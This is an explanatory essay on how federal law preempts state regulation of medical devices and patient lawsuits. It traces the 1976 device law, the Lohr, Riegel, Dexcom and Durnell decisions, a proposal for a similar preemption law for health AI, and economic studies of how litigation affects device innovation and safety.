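The FDA rejected most of California's application for exemptions from federal preemption. On October 10, 1980, it refused to exempt eight sections of the state's Sherman Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Law as they applied to devices. It also refused to exempt a provision on hearing aids and a requirement that eye devices meet two national industry standards. The pre-2022 version of *§ 808.55* of the Code of Federal Regulations listed exemptions for only two California provisions, both in the state's Business and Professions Code.

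Section 360k(a) of the 1976 law probably displaced California's premarket approval requirement for devices that needed federal approval, because a second approval is plainly an additional requirement. Thomason and colleagues cite the FDA's regulations as showing that the law preempted California's requirement, but the FDA's ruling does not by itself show that the agency considered premarket approval. The *Riegel* opinion cites sections 26670 to 26693 of California's 1970 law for that requirement, and none of the sections in the ruling fall in that range.

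Other states did better with narrower rules, many of them about hearing aids. The 2001 Code of Federal Regulations lists FDA rulings on requirements from 21 states and the District of Columbia. Massachusetts passed its hearing aid law in January 1978, after the federal law took effect. The FDA let the state require a hearing test for buyers under 18 but not for adults, who could waive a medical evaluation under federal rules. Maine and Ohio each kept a rule on the condition that they use the federal definition of a "used hearing aid", but both lost other rules.

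FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) created a national category of hearing aids sold without a prescription and withdrew earlier preemption rulings that the change made obsolete. As of June 2026, no state still had an exemption, and the only ruling on state law left in the regulations was the one against California.

### The case for a similar law on health AI

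Thomason and colleagues want Congress to do for AI in health care roughly what it did for devices. Thomason's coauthors include Bucshon, a former Republican congressman who helped lead the House health subcommittee, and Brian Miller, a former FDA medical officer. The group argues that before 1976 states wrote their own rules because federal ones were lacking, that these rules conflicted and raised costs, and that unsafe products could go to the states with the weakest rules. In their view, Congress solved both problems by combining federal review with preemption.

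They see the same pattern in state AI laws. Several states have passed or proposed laws on "high-risk" AI that make no exception for medical products. A wellness app that the FDA exempts from review might still have to meet separate rules in California and Colorado. (Colorado has since replaced the law they cite.) They also worry that small developers, such as doctors working with a few programmers, would struggle with these rules more than large companies.

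Their proposal is much narrower than the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It would preempt only state rules on health AI products, leaving states in control of how doctors use them. In return, the FDA would offer new, voluntary routes to market. It would review a device with built-in AI in two stages, first the components and then the whole product. For software sold on its own, developers would have to keep monitoring its performance after release. The authors accept that the 1976 system needs updating, partly because the FDA has come to rely more on clearance than on full approval.

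The paper's two complaints about the period before 1976 call for different remedies. If unsafe products were going to states with weak rules, a federal floor would have stopped them without displacing California's law. The paper describes the 1976 law as a national floor for safety, but section 360k(a) is a ceiling. Only the claim that state rules conflicted, or that complying with all of them cost too much, supports displacing stricter state rules.

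### How many states had rules, and did they conflict?

The *Riegel* opinion cites a 1997 article by Leflar and Adler that identified 13 state statutes governing medical devices as of 1976, so at most about a quarter of the states had one. The FDA's regulations list 21 states, but that list includes rules passed after 1976, such as those in Massachusetts.

There is little evidence that state device rules conflicted. Thomason and colleagues write that manufacturers often faced conflicting demands, but they name only one state, California, and give no example of two rules that a manufacturer could not both obey. When the Senate committee discussed why the country needed a device law, it covered quack machines, injuries and slow court cases, but not conflicting state rules. O'Reilly's list of what the industry's negotiators wanted includes faster market access, lower costs and a lighter process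 than the one for drugs, but not relief from state regulation.

Some state rules could have been expensive even without conflicting. If ten states had each required their own approval of a new pacemaker, the maker could have obeyed all of them by applying ten times and waiting for the slowest. Congress may have wanted to prevent this before more states followed California, which would have been a reasonable aim. If so, the clause mostly prevented a future patchwork, and we cannot learn from 1976 how much damage a real one does. Thomason and colleagues say that preemption brought significant benefits, but they do not compare costs, delays or injuries before and after the law.

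States were not the main source of the federal design either, although supporters of state regulation often say that states try out policies Congress can later adopt. President Kennedy proposed federal premarket approval for devices in 1962, eight years before California acted. Hutt and O'Reilly both trace the three classes to the Cooper Committee. O'Reilly adds that the drafters took the manufacturing standards from federal drug law, and he suspects they took the phrase "substantial equivalence" from patent law. California's law did have much in common with the federal one, including premarket approval, manufacturing standards and inspections, but neither Hutt nor O'Reilly mentions California as a model.

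Congress could still have learned from California's results, since the state's law was more than five years old when the federal one passed. Neither drafter describes anyone checking whether California's approval process had kept dangerous devices off the market, and this became much harder to find out once federal law displaced state requirements.

The 1976 record gives more support to the other half of the proposal by Thomason and colleagues, a better federal review, but it also shows how long a promised review can take. They want the FDA to hire more software engineers and AI specialists, and the FDA of 1976 also needed staff and money it did not get. Congress could guard against such a delay by writing the FDA's narrow reading of section 360k(a) into a health AI law, so that state rules for a type of product would stay in force until the FDA had issued specific requirements for it.

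## Riegel v. Medtronic: immunity for fully reviewed devices

A patient injured by a medical device can usually sue the manufacturer if the FDA found only that the device was equivalent to an older one. If the FDA fully reviewed the device, federal law bars most suits over its design and warnings. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Both cases interpreted section 360k(a), the preemption clause that Congress wrote in 1976 mainly with state regulators in mind.

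### The two routes to market

A manufacturer seeking premarket approval (PMA) typically sends the FDA a multivolume application. According to *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, it includes all the studies of the device that the company knows about or should know about, descriptions of the device's components and how the factory makes it, and the proposed label. The FDA may consult outside experts or ask for more data. It weighs the device's likely benefits against its likely harms and approves it if there is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under a related humanitarian procedure, the FDA approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

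After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The FDA must withdraw its approval if it decides that the device is unsafe when used as labeled.

The Congressional Research Service explains that a new device must have the same intended use as the older one to get 510(k) clearance. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show with data that the new device is safe and effective and raises no different safety questions.

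In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court put the average premarket approval (PMA) review at 1,200 hours and the average 510(k) review at 20. The Court repeated the 1,200-hour figure in *Riegel*, at least twelve years after the figure was produced, so these numbers are a better guide to the contrast between the two routes than to the FDA's current workload. Most devices take the shorter route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and approved 32 through PMA, about 1% of the total.

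### Lohr: clearance does not block a suit

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after a part of her Medtronic pacemaker allegedly failed. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. She and her husband sued over its design, manufacture and warnings, and Medtronic argued that section 360k(a) barred all these claims.

The Supreme Court let all the claims go ahead. The FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to an older device but had not required a particular design, so a state-law duty to design it better did not add to any federal design requirement. Federal manufacturing and labeling rules did apply to the pacemaker, but they also applied to nearly every other device. The Court followed the FDA's narrow reading of section 360k(a), under which such general rules did not displace state law.

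Some suits over cleared devices are still preempted after *Lohr*. The FDA sometimes writes detailed rules for one type of product, as it did for tampon warnings. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that the tampon rules preempted a warning claim.

Medtronic lost in *Lohr*, but five justices agreed that the duties behind negligence and strict liability (liability for a defective product even without carelessness) can count as state "requirements", which would help the company later. One of the five, Justice Breyer, voted for the Lohrs because he saw no specific federal requirement that conflicted with their claims. A device that had gone through full review would be subject to such requirements.

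### Riegel and the burst catheter

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and his doctor tried to widen a coronary artery by inflating a Medtronic balloon catheter inside it. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries as diseased and calcified as Riegel's, and warned against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery.

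A jury might well have blamed the doctor, but the case never reached one because the lower courts held that federal law barred nearly all of the claims against Medtronic. The Supreme Court agreed, 8 to 1.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, first concluded that the federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter. The FDA had reviewed the catheter for safety, whereas 510(k) review covers only equivalence. Medtronic also had to make the catheter with almost no deviation from the approved specifications, because the FDA had judged the device acceptably safe and effective in that form.

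Scalia then had to decide whether New York's tort law imposed requirements of its own. He relied on the five votes in *Lohr* and on earlier decisions about cigarettes and pesticides, which had treated tort duties as requirements. He reasoned that if New York law required a catheter that was safer but less effective than the one the FDA had approved, it would disrupt the federal decision as much as a state regulation with the same effect. The Riegels argued that negligence law covers all products and so is not a requirement "with respect to" a device. Scalia answered that their suit depended on applying that law to the catheter.

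Scalia also argued that juries are worse placed than regulators to set safety standards, because a jury meets the injured patient and "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", while the patients the design helped are not in court. This is a real weakness of tort law, but it doesn't show whether Congress meant to remove it. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority because of the statute's wording, pointed out that nothing in the law's history suggested Congress thought lawsuits were holding back new devices.

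Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had read the statute to do something Congress never intended. By early 1976, more than 500 suits over the Dalkon Shield were pending, and Congress knew about them. If Congress had meant to end suits over approved devices, she would have expected someone to say so and to offer injured patients some other compensation.

Her comparison with drugs is harder to answer. The FDA had reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938, at least as rigorously as it later reviewed devices, and patients had kept suing drug makers throughout. She thought Congress added a preemption clause for devices because states such as California had begun approving devices themselves, which no state had done for drugs. Scalia replied that Congress could have put the clause in the drug law too if it had wanted to treat the two alike. His reply explains how the two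 laws differ, but not why a patient with a faulty heart valve should have fewer rights than one harmed by a heart drug.

Ginsburg also thought that manufacturers would still have defenses without the majority's rule. They could show the jury that the FDA had approved the device, or argue that a particular claim conflicted with the FDA's decision. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough review may miss a device's problems and that lawsuits gave consumers a separate layer of protection. By 2008 the FDA had changed its position and supported Medtronic.

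### What a patient can still sue over

*Riegel* still allowed parallel claims, which concern conduct that also broke a federal requirement. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court had already restricted how patients could use federal violations. People injured by bone screws had sued a consulting company that helped the manufacturer obtain 510(k) clearance, alleging that the FDA had been misled. The Court held that federal law impliedly preempted these "fraud-on-the-FDA" claims. Congress had left enforcement of the device law to the federal government, and the Court feared that applicants would otherwise have to consider fifty states' tort systems when complying with the FDA's requirements.

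*Buckman* has also affected state laws that protect drug makers from suits over FDA-approved drugs. Several of these laws remove the protection if the company withheld or misrepresented important information. According to the Congressional Research Service, two federal appeals courts have held that patients cannot use this exception by proving the fraud themselves, while another has allowed it.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that *Riegel* and *Buckman* together leave a "narrow gap" for patients' claims. The patient has to show that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, but the claim must rest on a duty that state law already imposed.

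Suppose the FDA approves an implanted wire with insulation 0.3 millimeters thick, and the wire cracks inside a patient. If she argues that 0.3 millimeters was too thin, *Riegel* bars her claim because she is asking for a different design from the one the FDA approved. If she can show that the factory made her wire's insulation only 0.2 millimeters thick, her claim can probably go ahead, since the manufacturer departed from the approved design and was arguably careless under state law. If she argues that the company won approval by hiding bad test results, *Buckman* bars the claim.

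Courts disagree about whether patients can sue a device company for failing to report earlier injuries to the FDA. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits have allowed some of these suits, reasoning that a manufacturer's state-law duty to warn can include reporting to the agency. Other courts see them as private attempts to enforce federal law, which *Buckman* forbids. One Ninth Circuit judge pointed out that even when a court allows the suit, the patient has to prove that the missing reports would have reached her doctor and changed her treatment.

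The result can depend on the judge. In *DiToto v. Nevro*, a federal judge in Maryland ruled in May 2026 that claims over manufacturing, unreported injuries, training and sales statements could proceed against the maker of a PMA device. Six days earlier, a ruling in the same district had rejected a failure-to-report claim against Medtronic. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, objects in *DiToto Is a Total Mess* that the patient's manufacturing claim relied on little more than the device's failure. The criticism is fair because a device can fail even if the factory followed the approved design exactly.

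In New York, the family of an infant with a PMA-approved cochlear implant fared worse in March 2026. Fluid had allegedly leaked into the implant and short-circuited it, and replacement surgery only partly succeeded. Federal law preempted the family's standard product liability claims, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*.

### The Sprint Fidelis leads

The Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a thin wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The defibrillator uses the lead to detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock that corrects it. If the lead fractures, the patient may receive painful shocks for no reason, or no shock when one is needed.

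The FDA approved the leads in 2004 as a supplement to an earlier approval. Medtronic recalled them in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, and said that fractures might have contributed to five deaths. The recall stopped further implants, but most patients kept their leads because removing one is dangerous.

The Supreme Court decided *Riegel* four months after the recall. Thousands of patients sued Medtronic, and the federal cases went to a single judge in Minnesota, who dismissed them in January 2009. The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal in October 2010. It ruled that federal law barred the claims that Medtronic should have designed the leads differently. The patients also argued that Medtronic should have used an FDA rule that lets makers of PMA devices strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. The court rejected this argument because the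 rule allowed but did not require the added warning, so a state-law duty to add one would go beyond federal law. It also held that *Buckman* barred the claims that Medtronic had failed to report injuries to the FDA.

The manufacturing claims failed because the patients had not identified a specific federal requirement that Medtronic broke in making the leads. The patients said they could not identify one without discovery because the approved specifications were in confidential files. One of the three judges agreed and would have let these claims continue. A patient in this position needs the company's documents to write a complaint specific enough to get access to them. Here preemption may have kept information from the public as well as compensation from patients, although we cannot know what the files would have shown.

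Medtronic nevertheless agreed that same month to pay $268 million to settle the litigation, without admitting fault. It still faced suits in state courts, and it had negotiated while the appeal was undecided. The settlement came to about $1,000 per implanted lead, though most of the leads had not fractured. Now that the law is more settled, a manufacturer that was winning on preemption would have less reason to pay.

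Some members of Congress tried to reverse *Riegel* with the Medical Device Safety Act of 2009. The bill would have added a savings clause to section 360k, retroactive to 1976, preserving suits for damages under state law. Its Senate sponsor, Edward Kennedy, had also sponsored the 1976 device law and had supported the Riegels in the Supreme Court. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

Congress has written savings clauses like this for other products. When it expanded the FDA's power over cosmetics in 2022, it barred states from adding their own rules on matters such as injury reporting and recalls, but it expressly preserved suits for damages. People injured by a PMA-approved heart valve have no similar protection.

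### Dexcom: devices with no predecessor

A new device with nothing similar on the market cannot use 510(k) clearance. If its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA reviews the device and places it in class I or II. For class II devices, it also sets "special controls" that the device and later ones of the same type must meet. Many novel AI devices take this route.

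The Supreme Court has never decided whether De Novo classification preempts tort suits. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held in July 2024 that it can. Katelyn Dickson, who has type 1 diabetes, used Dexcom's G6, a skin patch that measures blood sugar continuously. She alleged that in October 2022 it failed to alert her when her blood sugar fell dangerously low, and that she crashed her car at 65 miles per hour as a result. She was pregnant at the time, and the user guide told pregnant women not to use the device.

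The court found that the special controls were specific enough to count as federal requirements. They set performance standards for this type of glucose monitor and require the label to describe the monitor's accuracy in each of five blood sugar ranges and how often it misses an alert. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had broken any of these rules. The court therefore dismissed her design claim, but let her try again on the failure-to-warn claim if she could show that new evidence had called for a different label.

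Dickson had cited a sharp rise in reported injuries, from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023. The court was right that these numbers alone proved little, since the G6 was new in 2018 and many more people may have been using it by 2023. Her amended complaint relied on a researcher's analysis of the reports, but he had warned that counts are misleading without usage figures. In the second *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* ruling (2024), the court dismissed the failure-to-warn claim as well and refused her request for discovery. Dexcom presumably knew how many people used its monitors, so discovery might have supplied the missing usage figures.

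It is unclear whether other courts should follow *Dickson*. One reason to follow it is that the FDA reviews a De Novo device for safety, as it does in a PMA review, rather than only comparing it with an older product. But special controls often specify what the manufacturer must test and disclose while leaving much of the design open, which is closer to *Lohr*, where the FDA had not required any particular design. In *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, published five days after the first ruling, Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024) predicted that the Supreme Court would reject preemption for De Novo devices because the Court focuses on statutory text. They also argued that the Court should reject it, since suits provide a backstop when a new technology goes wrong.

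The reasoning in *Dickson* could apply well beyond De Novo devices. Once the FDA has classified the first device of a type, competitors can usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance by showing that their devices are equivalent, and the same special controls apply to those devices. If the controls preempt suits over the first device, they should preempt similar suits over later ones. Manufacturers could then gain much of *Riegel*'s protection without a full review. For now, *Dickson* is a single trial court's decision and does not bind other courts, though a federal court in California reached a similar result in August 2024.

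Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI strengthens the case for allowing suits. Some AI software keeps changing as it receives new data, and even its developers may not be able to explain its output, so a review before sale is less likely to catch its faults. The argument is strongest for software that keeps learning after the FDA has reviewed it. If the manufacturer freezes the model before review, the FDA reviews the same product patients will use, though the model may still be hard to understand.

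### Durnell: from devices to pesticide labels

In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Roundup case decided on June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court applied *Riegel* to pesticide labels, which the EPA approves. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that *Riegel* was "dispositive". The preemption clauses for pesticide labels and medical devices are almost identical. Like the FDA, the EPA reviews a product's safety before sale and must find that its label is not false or misleading, and the manufacturer must then use the approved label. The majority reasoned that if FDA approval of a catheter displaces further state requirements, EPA approval of a weedkiller's label must do so too.

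In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), an earlier decision about the same pesticide law, the Court had allowed some claims over an approved label, so the majority in John Durnell's case had to distinguish it. Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) explains that the claims in *Bates* were about whether a pesticide worked, which the EPA does not check when it registers a product, while Durnell's claim was about safety, which the EPA does check.

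Durnell also relied on a provision that registering a pesticide is no defense to an offense under the pesticide law. He argued that an approved label could therefore still be unlawful. The majority read the provision as covering only federal offenses, so it did not help someone suing under state law.

Justice Jackson's dissent used three examples to show which state claims she would treat as parallel. Federal rules require the word "CAUTION" on a pesticide that causes moderate skin irritation, so a state could not require "WARNING" instead, but it could make a company pay damages for leaving out "CAUTION". A state could also hold companies liable for omitting any warning needed to prevent unreasonable risks, because federal law already requires such warnings. She argued that Durnell's claim fell into this last group because the EPA had set no specific rule on warnings about long-term risks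 such as cancer.

Jackson did not think *Riegel* settled the matter. The device law has no provision quite like the pesticide law's ban on inadequate labels, and the Court in *Riegel* had declined to consider whether the Riegels had a parallel claim because they raised it too late. The pesticide law's provision on registration is good evidence for her view, since it shows that Congress did not treat the EPA's approval of a label as conclusive. The majority had a strong practical argument that Monsanto faced penalties for departing from the approved label. Jackson disputed even this, arguing that Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the EPA's prior approval.

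*Durnell* may also have settled a question that *Riegel* left open. Ginsburg had noted that the Court did not decide whether approval still preempts suits when evidence of a defect emerges only after the FDA approves a device. Durnell made a similar argument about new evidence on glyphosate, and the majority rejected it. According to Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the majority observed that the FDA's power to withdraw an approval had not stopped that approval from preempting suits in *Riegel*. An approved label would then keep preempting suits until the agency changed it, however old the review behind it, so the public's protection would depend on how quickly agencies act on new evidence.

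Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether an agency's action can preempt state law, since the Supremacy Clause refers only to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. No other justice joined his opinion. If more justices shared his doubt, *Riegel* would also be at risk, because the federal requirements there came from an FDA approval.

Other industries with similar preemption clauses may not get the same result. According to Dechert, another law firm that advises companies on product liability, the majority's list of such clauses includes the one on cosmetics labels. That clause has an exception for state product liability law, so an injured customer's suit may survive, unlike Durnell's.

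The next dispute over medical devices will probably concern parallel claims. Reed Smith wants defense lawyers to argue that these claims, like Durnell's, often compare state and federal duties at too general a level. That argument could succeed against patients who rely on the FDA's broad rules about good manufacturing. It is weaker where a company departed from the exact design the FDA approved, or failed to report a death as FDA rules required, because the federal duty is then specific.

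## What changed for devices after Riegel: the measurements

After *Riegel* in February 2008, federal law clearly barred most suits over PMA devices but not suits over devices with only 510(k) clearance, so researchers can compare the two groups. If lawsuits influence which devices companies develop, or how safe those devices are, the groups should have diverged after the ruling. Economists have compared them on new products and lawsuits, but the evidence on injuries is less direct.

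### Why lawsuits might slow new devices, or speed them up

The usual economic argument for preemption is that liability discourages innovation. In 2009, when Congress was considering a bill to reverse *Riegel*, the Heritage Foundation's *Killing Americans by Stifling Medical Innovation* credited progress in devices to "a uniform set of rules" created by preemption and FDA regulation. It argued that these rules gave investors a reason to fund huge development costs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) quotes a broader version of the argument from the economist Michael Porter, who wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

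Lawsuits can also push a company to bring out a new product sooner. Galasso and Luo model a company deciding whether to replace a device that has led to suits. Customers will pay less for the old version and each sale of it may lead to another suit, but replacing it means paying to develop a safer one. Suppose the device has 10,000 customers, bad publicity lowers what each will pay by $500, and each sale of the old version adds $1,000 in expected legal costs. Keeping the old version then costs the company $15 million. All else equal, it will switch if a safer version costs $10 million to develop, but not if it costs $20 million.

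The model omits some burdens of litigation. Lawsuits take up managers' time, and a redesign can help the plaintiffs, who may tell the jury that the company would not have changed a sound product. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case.

Three earlier studies found that the threat of liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to business size by 15%. At very high costs, it reduced innovation. The study compared different companies, so part of the link may exist because companies with novel products do more research and also pay more for liability insurance.

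Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that medical device patenting fell after states passed laws limiting the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers. The drop was mostly among inventors in those states. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment, and want it less once the law protects them.

The best support for the chilling argument comes from *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), which studied companies that supplied polymers for medical implants but made no devices themselves. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market, and innovation in implants that depended on their polymers fell sharply. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. Implants earned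 these companies little compared with what mass lawsuits could cost them, so leaving made sense. Congress could address that problem by protecting suppliers, without restricting suits against the company that designed the implant.

### New products after the ruling

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) tested whether manufacturers responded to *Riegel*. Immunity is worth more to a company whose products are likely to injure people, so companies that care about liability should respond most in high-risk product categories. The study found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones.

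This is good evidence that companies noticed the ruling, but it does not show whether patients benefited. The additional approvals may be useful devices that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, or devices that companies would have improved or abandoned if they had still faced lawsuits. The result also measures only the change in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, so it would show a gain for the high-risk group even if approvals fell by 5% in that group and by 15% in the low-risk group.

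Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices, and consider this consistent with *Riegel* moving liability from manufacturers to doctors. Liability could have shifted this way in Charles Riegel's own case, where the doctor who had over-inflated the catheter was the obvious person left to sue once the claims against Medtronic were gone.

The change in treatment makes *Riegel*'s effect on safety harder to measure. If doctors became more careful about which patients received a device, injuries could fall even if the devices got worse. The 2016 study of state laws suggests that doctors who face more liability may also demand safer equipment. If so, *Riegel* may have increased the pressure on manufacturers from doctors even as it reduced the pressure from lawsuits. No one has measured the size of that increase.

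### What companies do while patients are suing them

In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, such as the one for pulmonary valves. For every company, device type and year, they recorded whether the company had applied to the FDA with a new product, by either the PMA or the 510(k) route, and whether it was facing mass litigation over that type. They counted only multidistrict litigation, in which the federal courts send similar suits to one judge for the stages before trial, as they did with the Sprint Fidelis cases. In 2018, about 97% of new federal suits against device companies were part of such proceedings.

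The regression compares each company's new applications for a device type in years when it faced mass litigation over that type with its applications in years when it did not. It adjusts for each company's usual rate of applications for each device type and for industry-wide changes from year to year, so a highly inventive company or a slow year for everyone does not distort the result. The remaining difference is the estimated effect of litigation.

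For device types that led to litigation at some point, companies submitted at least one new application in 37% of the years without active litigation. Active litigation lowered that chance by 13 to 16 percentage points, depending on which other factors the economists allowed for. The estimate that accounts for the number of injury and malfunction reports is 15.5 points, which lowers the chance to 21.5%, a drop of about 42%. Over the seven years that litigation typically lasts, a company would submit applications in about 1.5 of those years instead of 2.6, a loss of roughly three years' worth of applications at its usual rate.

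The estimate is fairly uncertain because mass litigation is rare. The data contain more than 215,000 individual suits, but these belong to only 37 mass litigations against 16 companies, involving 28 of the 2,089 device types. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about a sixth to a fall of about two thirds.

The slowdown was confined to the products in dispute, as the following estimates from Galasso and Luo show.

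| Company and products | Change in the yearly chance of a new application |
|---|---|
| Sued company, device type in litigation | Down 15 points |
| Other companies, same device type | Down 6 points |
| Sued company, closely related types (for example, other hip implants) | No clear change |
| Sued company, more distant types in the same medical specialty | Up 5 points |
| Other companies, closely related types | No clear change |

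The slowdown was also temporary, and applications returned to about their earlier level from the second year after the litigation ended. Applications stayed low until the end of both short and long litigations, which suggests that companies were waiting for the courts. If they had only needed time to develop something safer, new products should have started to appear late in the longest cases. People in the industry told the economists that companies worry about plaintiffs using a redesign against them.

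If so, slow courts cause much of the delay, which could be shortened without preemption. Galasso and Luo mention a proposal to set a fixed time limit for multidistrict proceedings. The delay can also hurt the patients the suits are meant to protect. A company may put off selling an improved device for years because its lawyers are still defending the old one.

Patenting did not slow during litigation and may have risen. The companies apparently kept inventing but delayed selling what they invented. This weakens the claim that lawsuits drain research money, at least at large companies. Small companies could fare much worse. The study covers industry leaders, which can move staff and money to other products, and it does not capture start-ups that never launched a device because investors feared lawsuits.

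Bad news about a device might explain part of the 40% drop. A faulty device leads to lawsuits, but it also puts off doctors, and a company may see little point in launching a new version while doctors are avoiding that type of product. In 2019 the FDA released a large set of injury reports that it had not previously made public. Cunningham and Kao (2024) found that where a company had high exposure to these reports in a product market, its chance of winning any new device approval fell by 41% relative to markets with no such reports. Some of those companies may have expected lawsuits to follow, so the effects of bad news and lawsuits are hard to separate even there.

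Galasso and Luo try to rule out this explanation. Allowing for recalls makes little difference to the estimated drop. When they compare the litigated device with the same company's most similar products in the same year, the drop shrinks to about 10 percentage points, or 26%, and the estimate becomes less certain. In a separate test using the FDA's undisclosed injury reports, they also find that litigation reduces new applications. Lawsuits probably delay new devices, but the delay may be shorter than the main estimate suggests.

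### Lawsuits after 2008

The economists then checked whether *Riegel* had reduced litigation. It might not have, because plaintiffs' lawyers had looked for ways around the ruling, such as by alleging manufacturing defects instead of design defects. The economists compared PMA devices with high-risk 510(k) devices, meaning device types for which a company had collected more than 1,200 injury and malfunction reports over the whole period. After 2008, the yearly chance that a company faced mass litigation fell by about 3 percentage points for PMA devices relative to the high-risk 510(k) devices.

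*Riegel* is the most likely cause, since the gap opened between the two groups that the ruling treated differently. But product liability suits became substantially more common nationwide over these decades. The relative drop could mean that suits over PMA devices became rarer, or it could partly reflect a rise in suits over cleared devices that PMA devices didn't share. In either case, *Riegel* would have protected manufacturers of PMA devices.

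The remaining litigation also seemed to delay new products less. Before 2008, active litigation over a PMA device lowered the yearly chance of a new application by 12 percentage points. After 2008, the estimated effect was almost zero. Galasso and Luo suggest that the surviving suits were more often about manufacturing mistakes, which give a company less reason to hold back a new design. This is plausible, but the post-2008 estimate is so imprecise that a 12-point drop is still just within its margin of error.

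Finally, the economists treated *Riegel* as an outside event that reduced litigation over PMA devices, and estimated how much applications for those devices rose as a result. This method, called instrumental variables, should separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of bad products. They estimated that litigation lowers the yearly chance of an application by 141 percentage points, which is impossible because that chance starts at 37%. They interpret the result as confirming that litigation reduces applications, and as a hint that their main estimate of the effect is too low.

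The 141-point estimate may be so large because *Riegel* both prevented some litigation and reassured companies that no one had yet sued. If those companies responded by launching more products, the method would attribute all the new products to the small drop in litigation. The underlying comparison is easier to interpret. Multiplying the 3-point fall in litigation by the 141-point estimate implies that, after *Riegel*, the yearly chance of a new application rose by about 4 points for PMA device types relative to high-risk 510(k) types. This fits with what Gentry and McMichael found using a different comparison, and it makes a modest increase in new devices the best-supported benefit of the ruling.

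That benefit came from lower liability, so it is weak evidence for the Heritage Foundation's point about uniform rules. A single national liability standard would also have been uniform but would have left companies exposed to suits. None of these studies tested whether differences among states' tort laws had held back any device.

### Were the devices that followed a lawsuit safer?

Galasso and Luo also estimate that devices introduced during litigation later had about 75% fewer reports of injury or death than devices of the same type that the same company had introduced before it. The share of reports that were serious was also 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards.

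Those are very large changes. Injuries and deaths make up only about 36% of reports across the FDA's public database, so the share could fall 47 points only for device types that started well above that average. The economists describe their measures as "far from perfect", mainly because they do not know how many patients used each device.

The economists could not calculate an injury rate, so they used the share of reports that were serious. That share can fall while a device becomes more dangerous. Suppose an old device has 10,000 users and 100 reports, 20 of them serious, and its replacement has the same number of users but 300 reports, 30 of them serious. The serious share has dropped from 20% to 10%, yet a patient's risk of serious injury has risen by half. To guard against this, the economists also checked the number of serious reports, which fell too. But that number would also fall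 if doctors used the new device less, as they might after years of bad publicity.

Two other changes could make the later devices look safer than they were. Doctors may have stopped using products of that type on their sickest patients, who are the most likely to be hurt. Litigation may also have prompted patients and their lawyers to report old injuries, which would inflate the injury counts for the earlier devices.

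Patents give some independent support because they do not depend on how many patients used a device. The economists searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure". During litigation, the share of a company's patents that mentioned safety or product problems rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an overall share of 6.6%. It returned to its earlier level when the litigation ended. Companies seem to work harder on safety while patients are suing them, though a patent shows what a company was trying to do, not whether patients were better off.

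### Devices moved to lighter review

We can also learn what lawsuits contribute by looking at what happens when the FDA relaxes its own rules and leaves more to the courts. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. The FDA moved 12 types, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, from class III to class II on its own initiative, so new versions no longer needed full premarket approval. It moved a larger group of simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, where most need no review before sale. Rogers compared the reclassified devices with three sets of other devices: ones with a similar earlier record, ones that treat similar conditions, and ones that the FDA reclassified only later.

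Moving devices into classes with lighter review led to many more products. After a move from class III to class II, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The increase was largest among companies with the least experience of FDA procedures. After a move from class II to class I, new companies entered the market and the prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%. These gains are larger and clearer than any that researchers have traced to *Riegel*. This suggests that the cost of federal review held back these established products more than lawsuits did.

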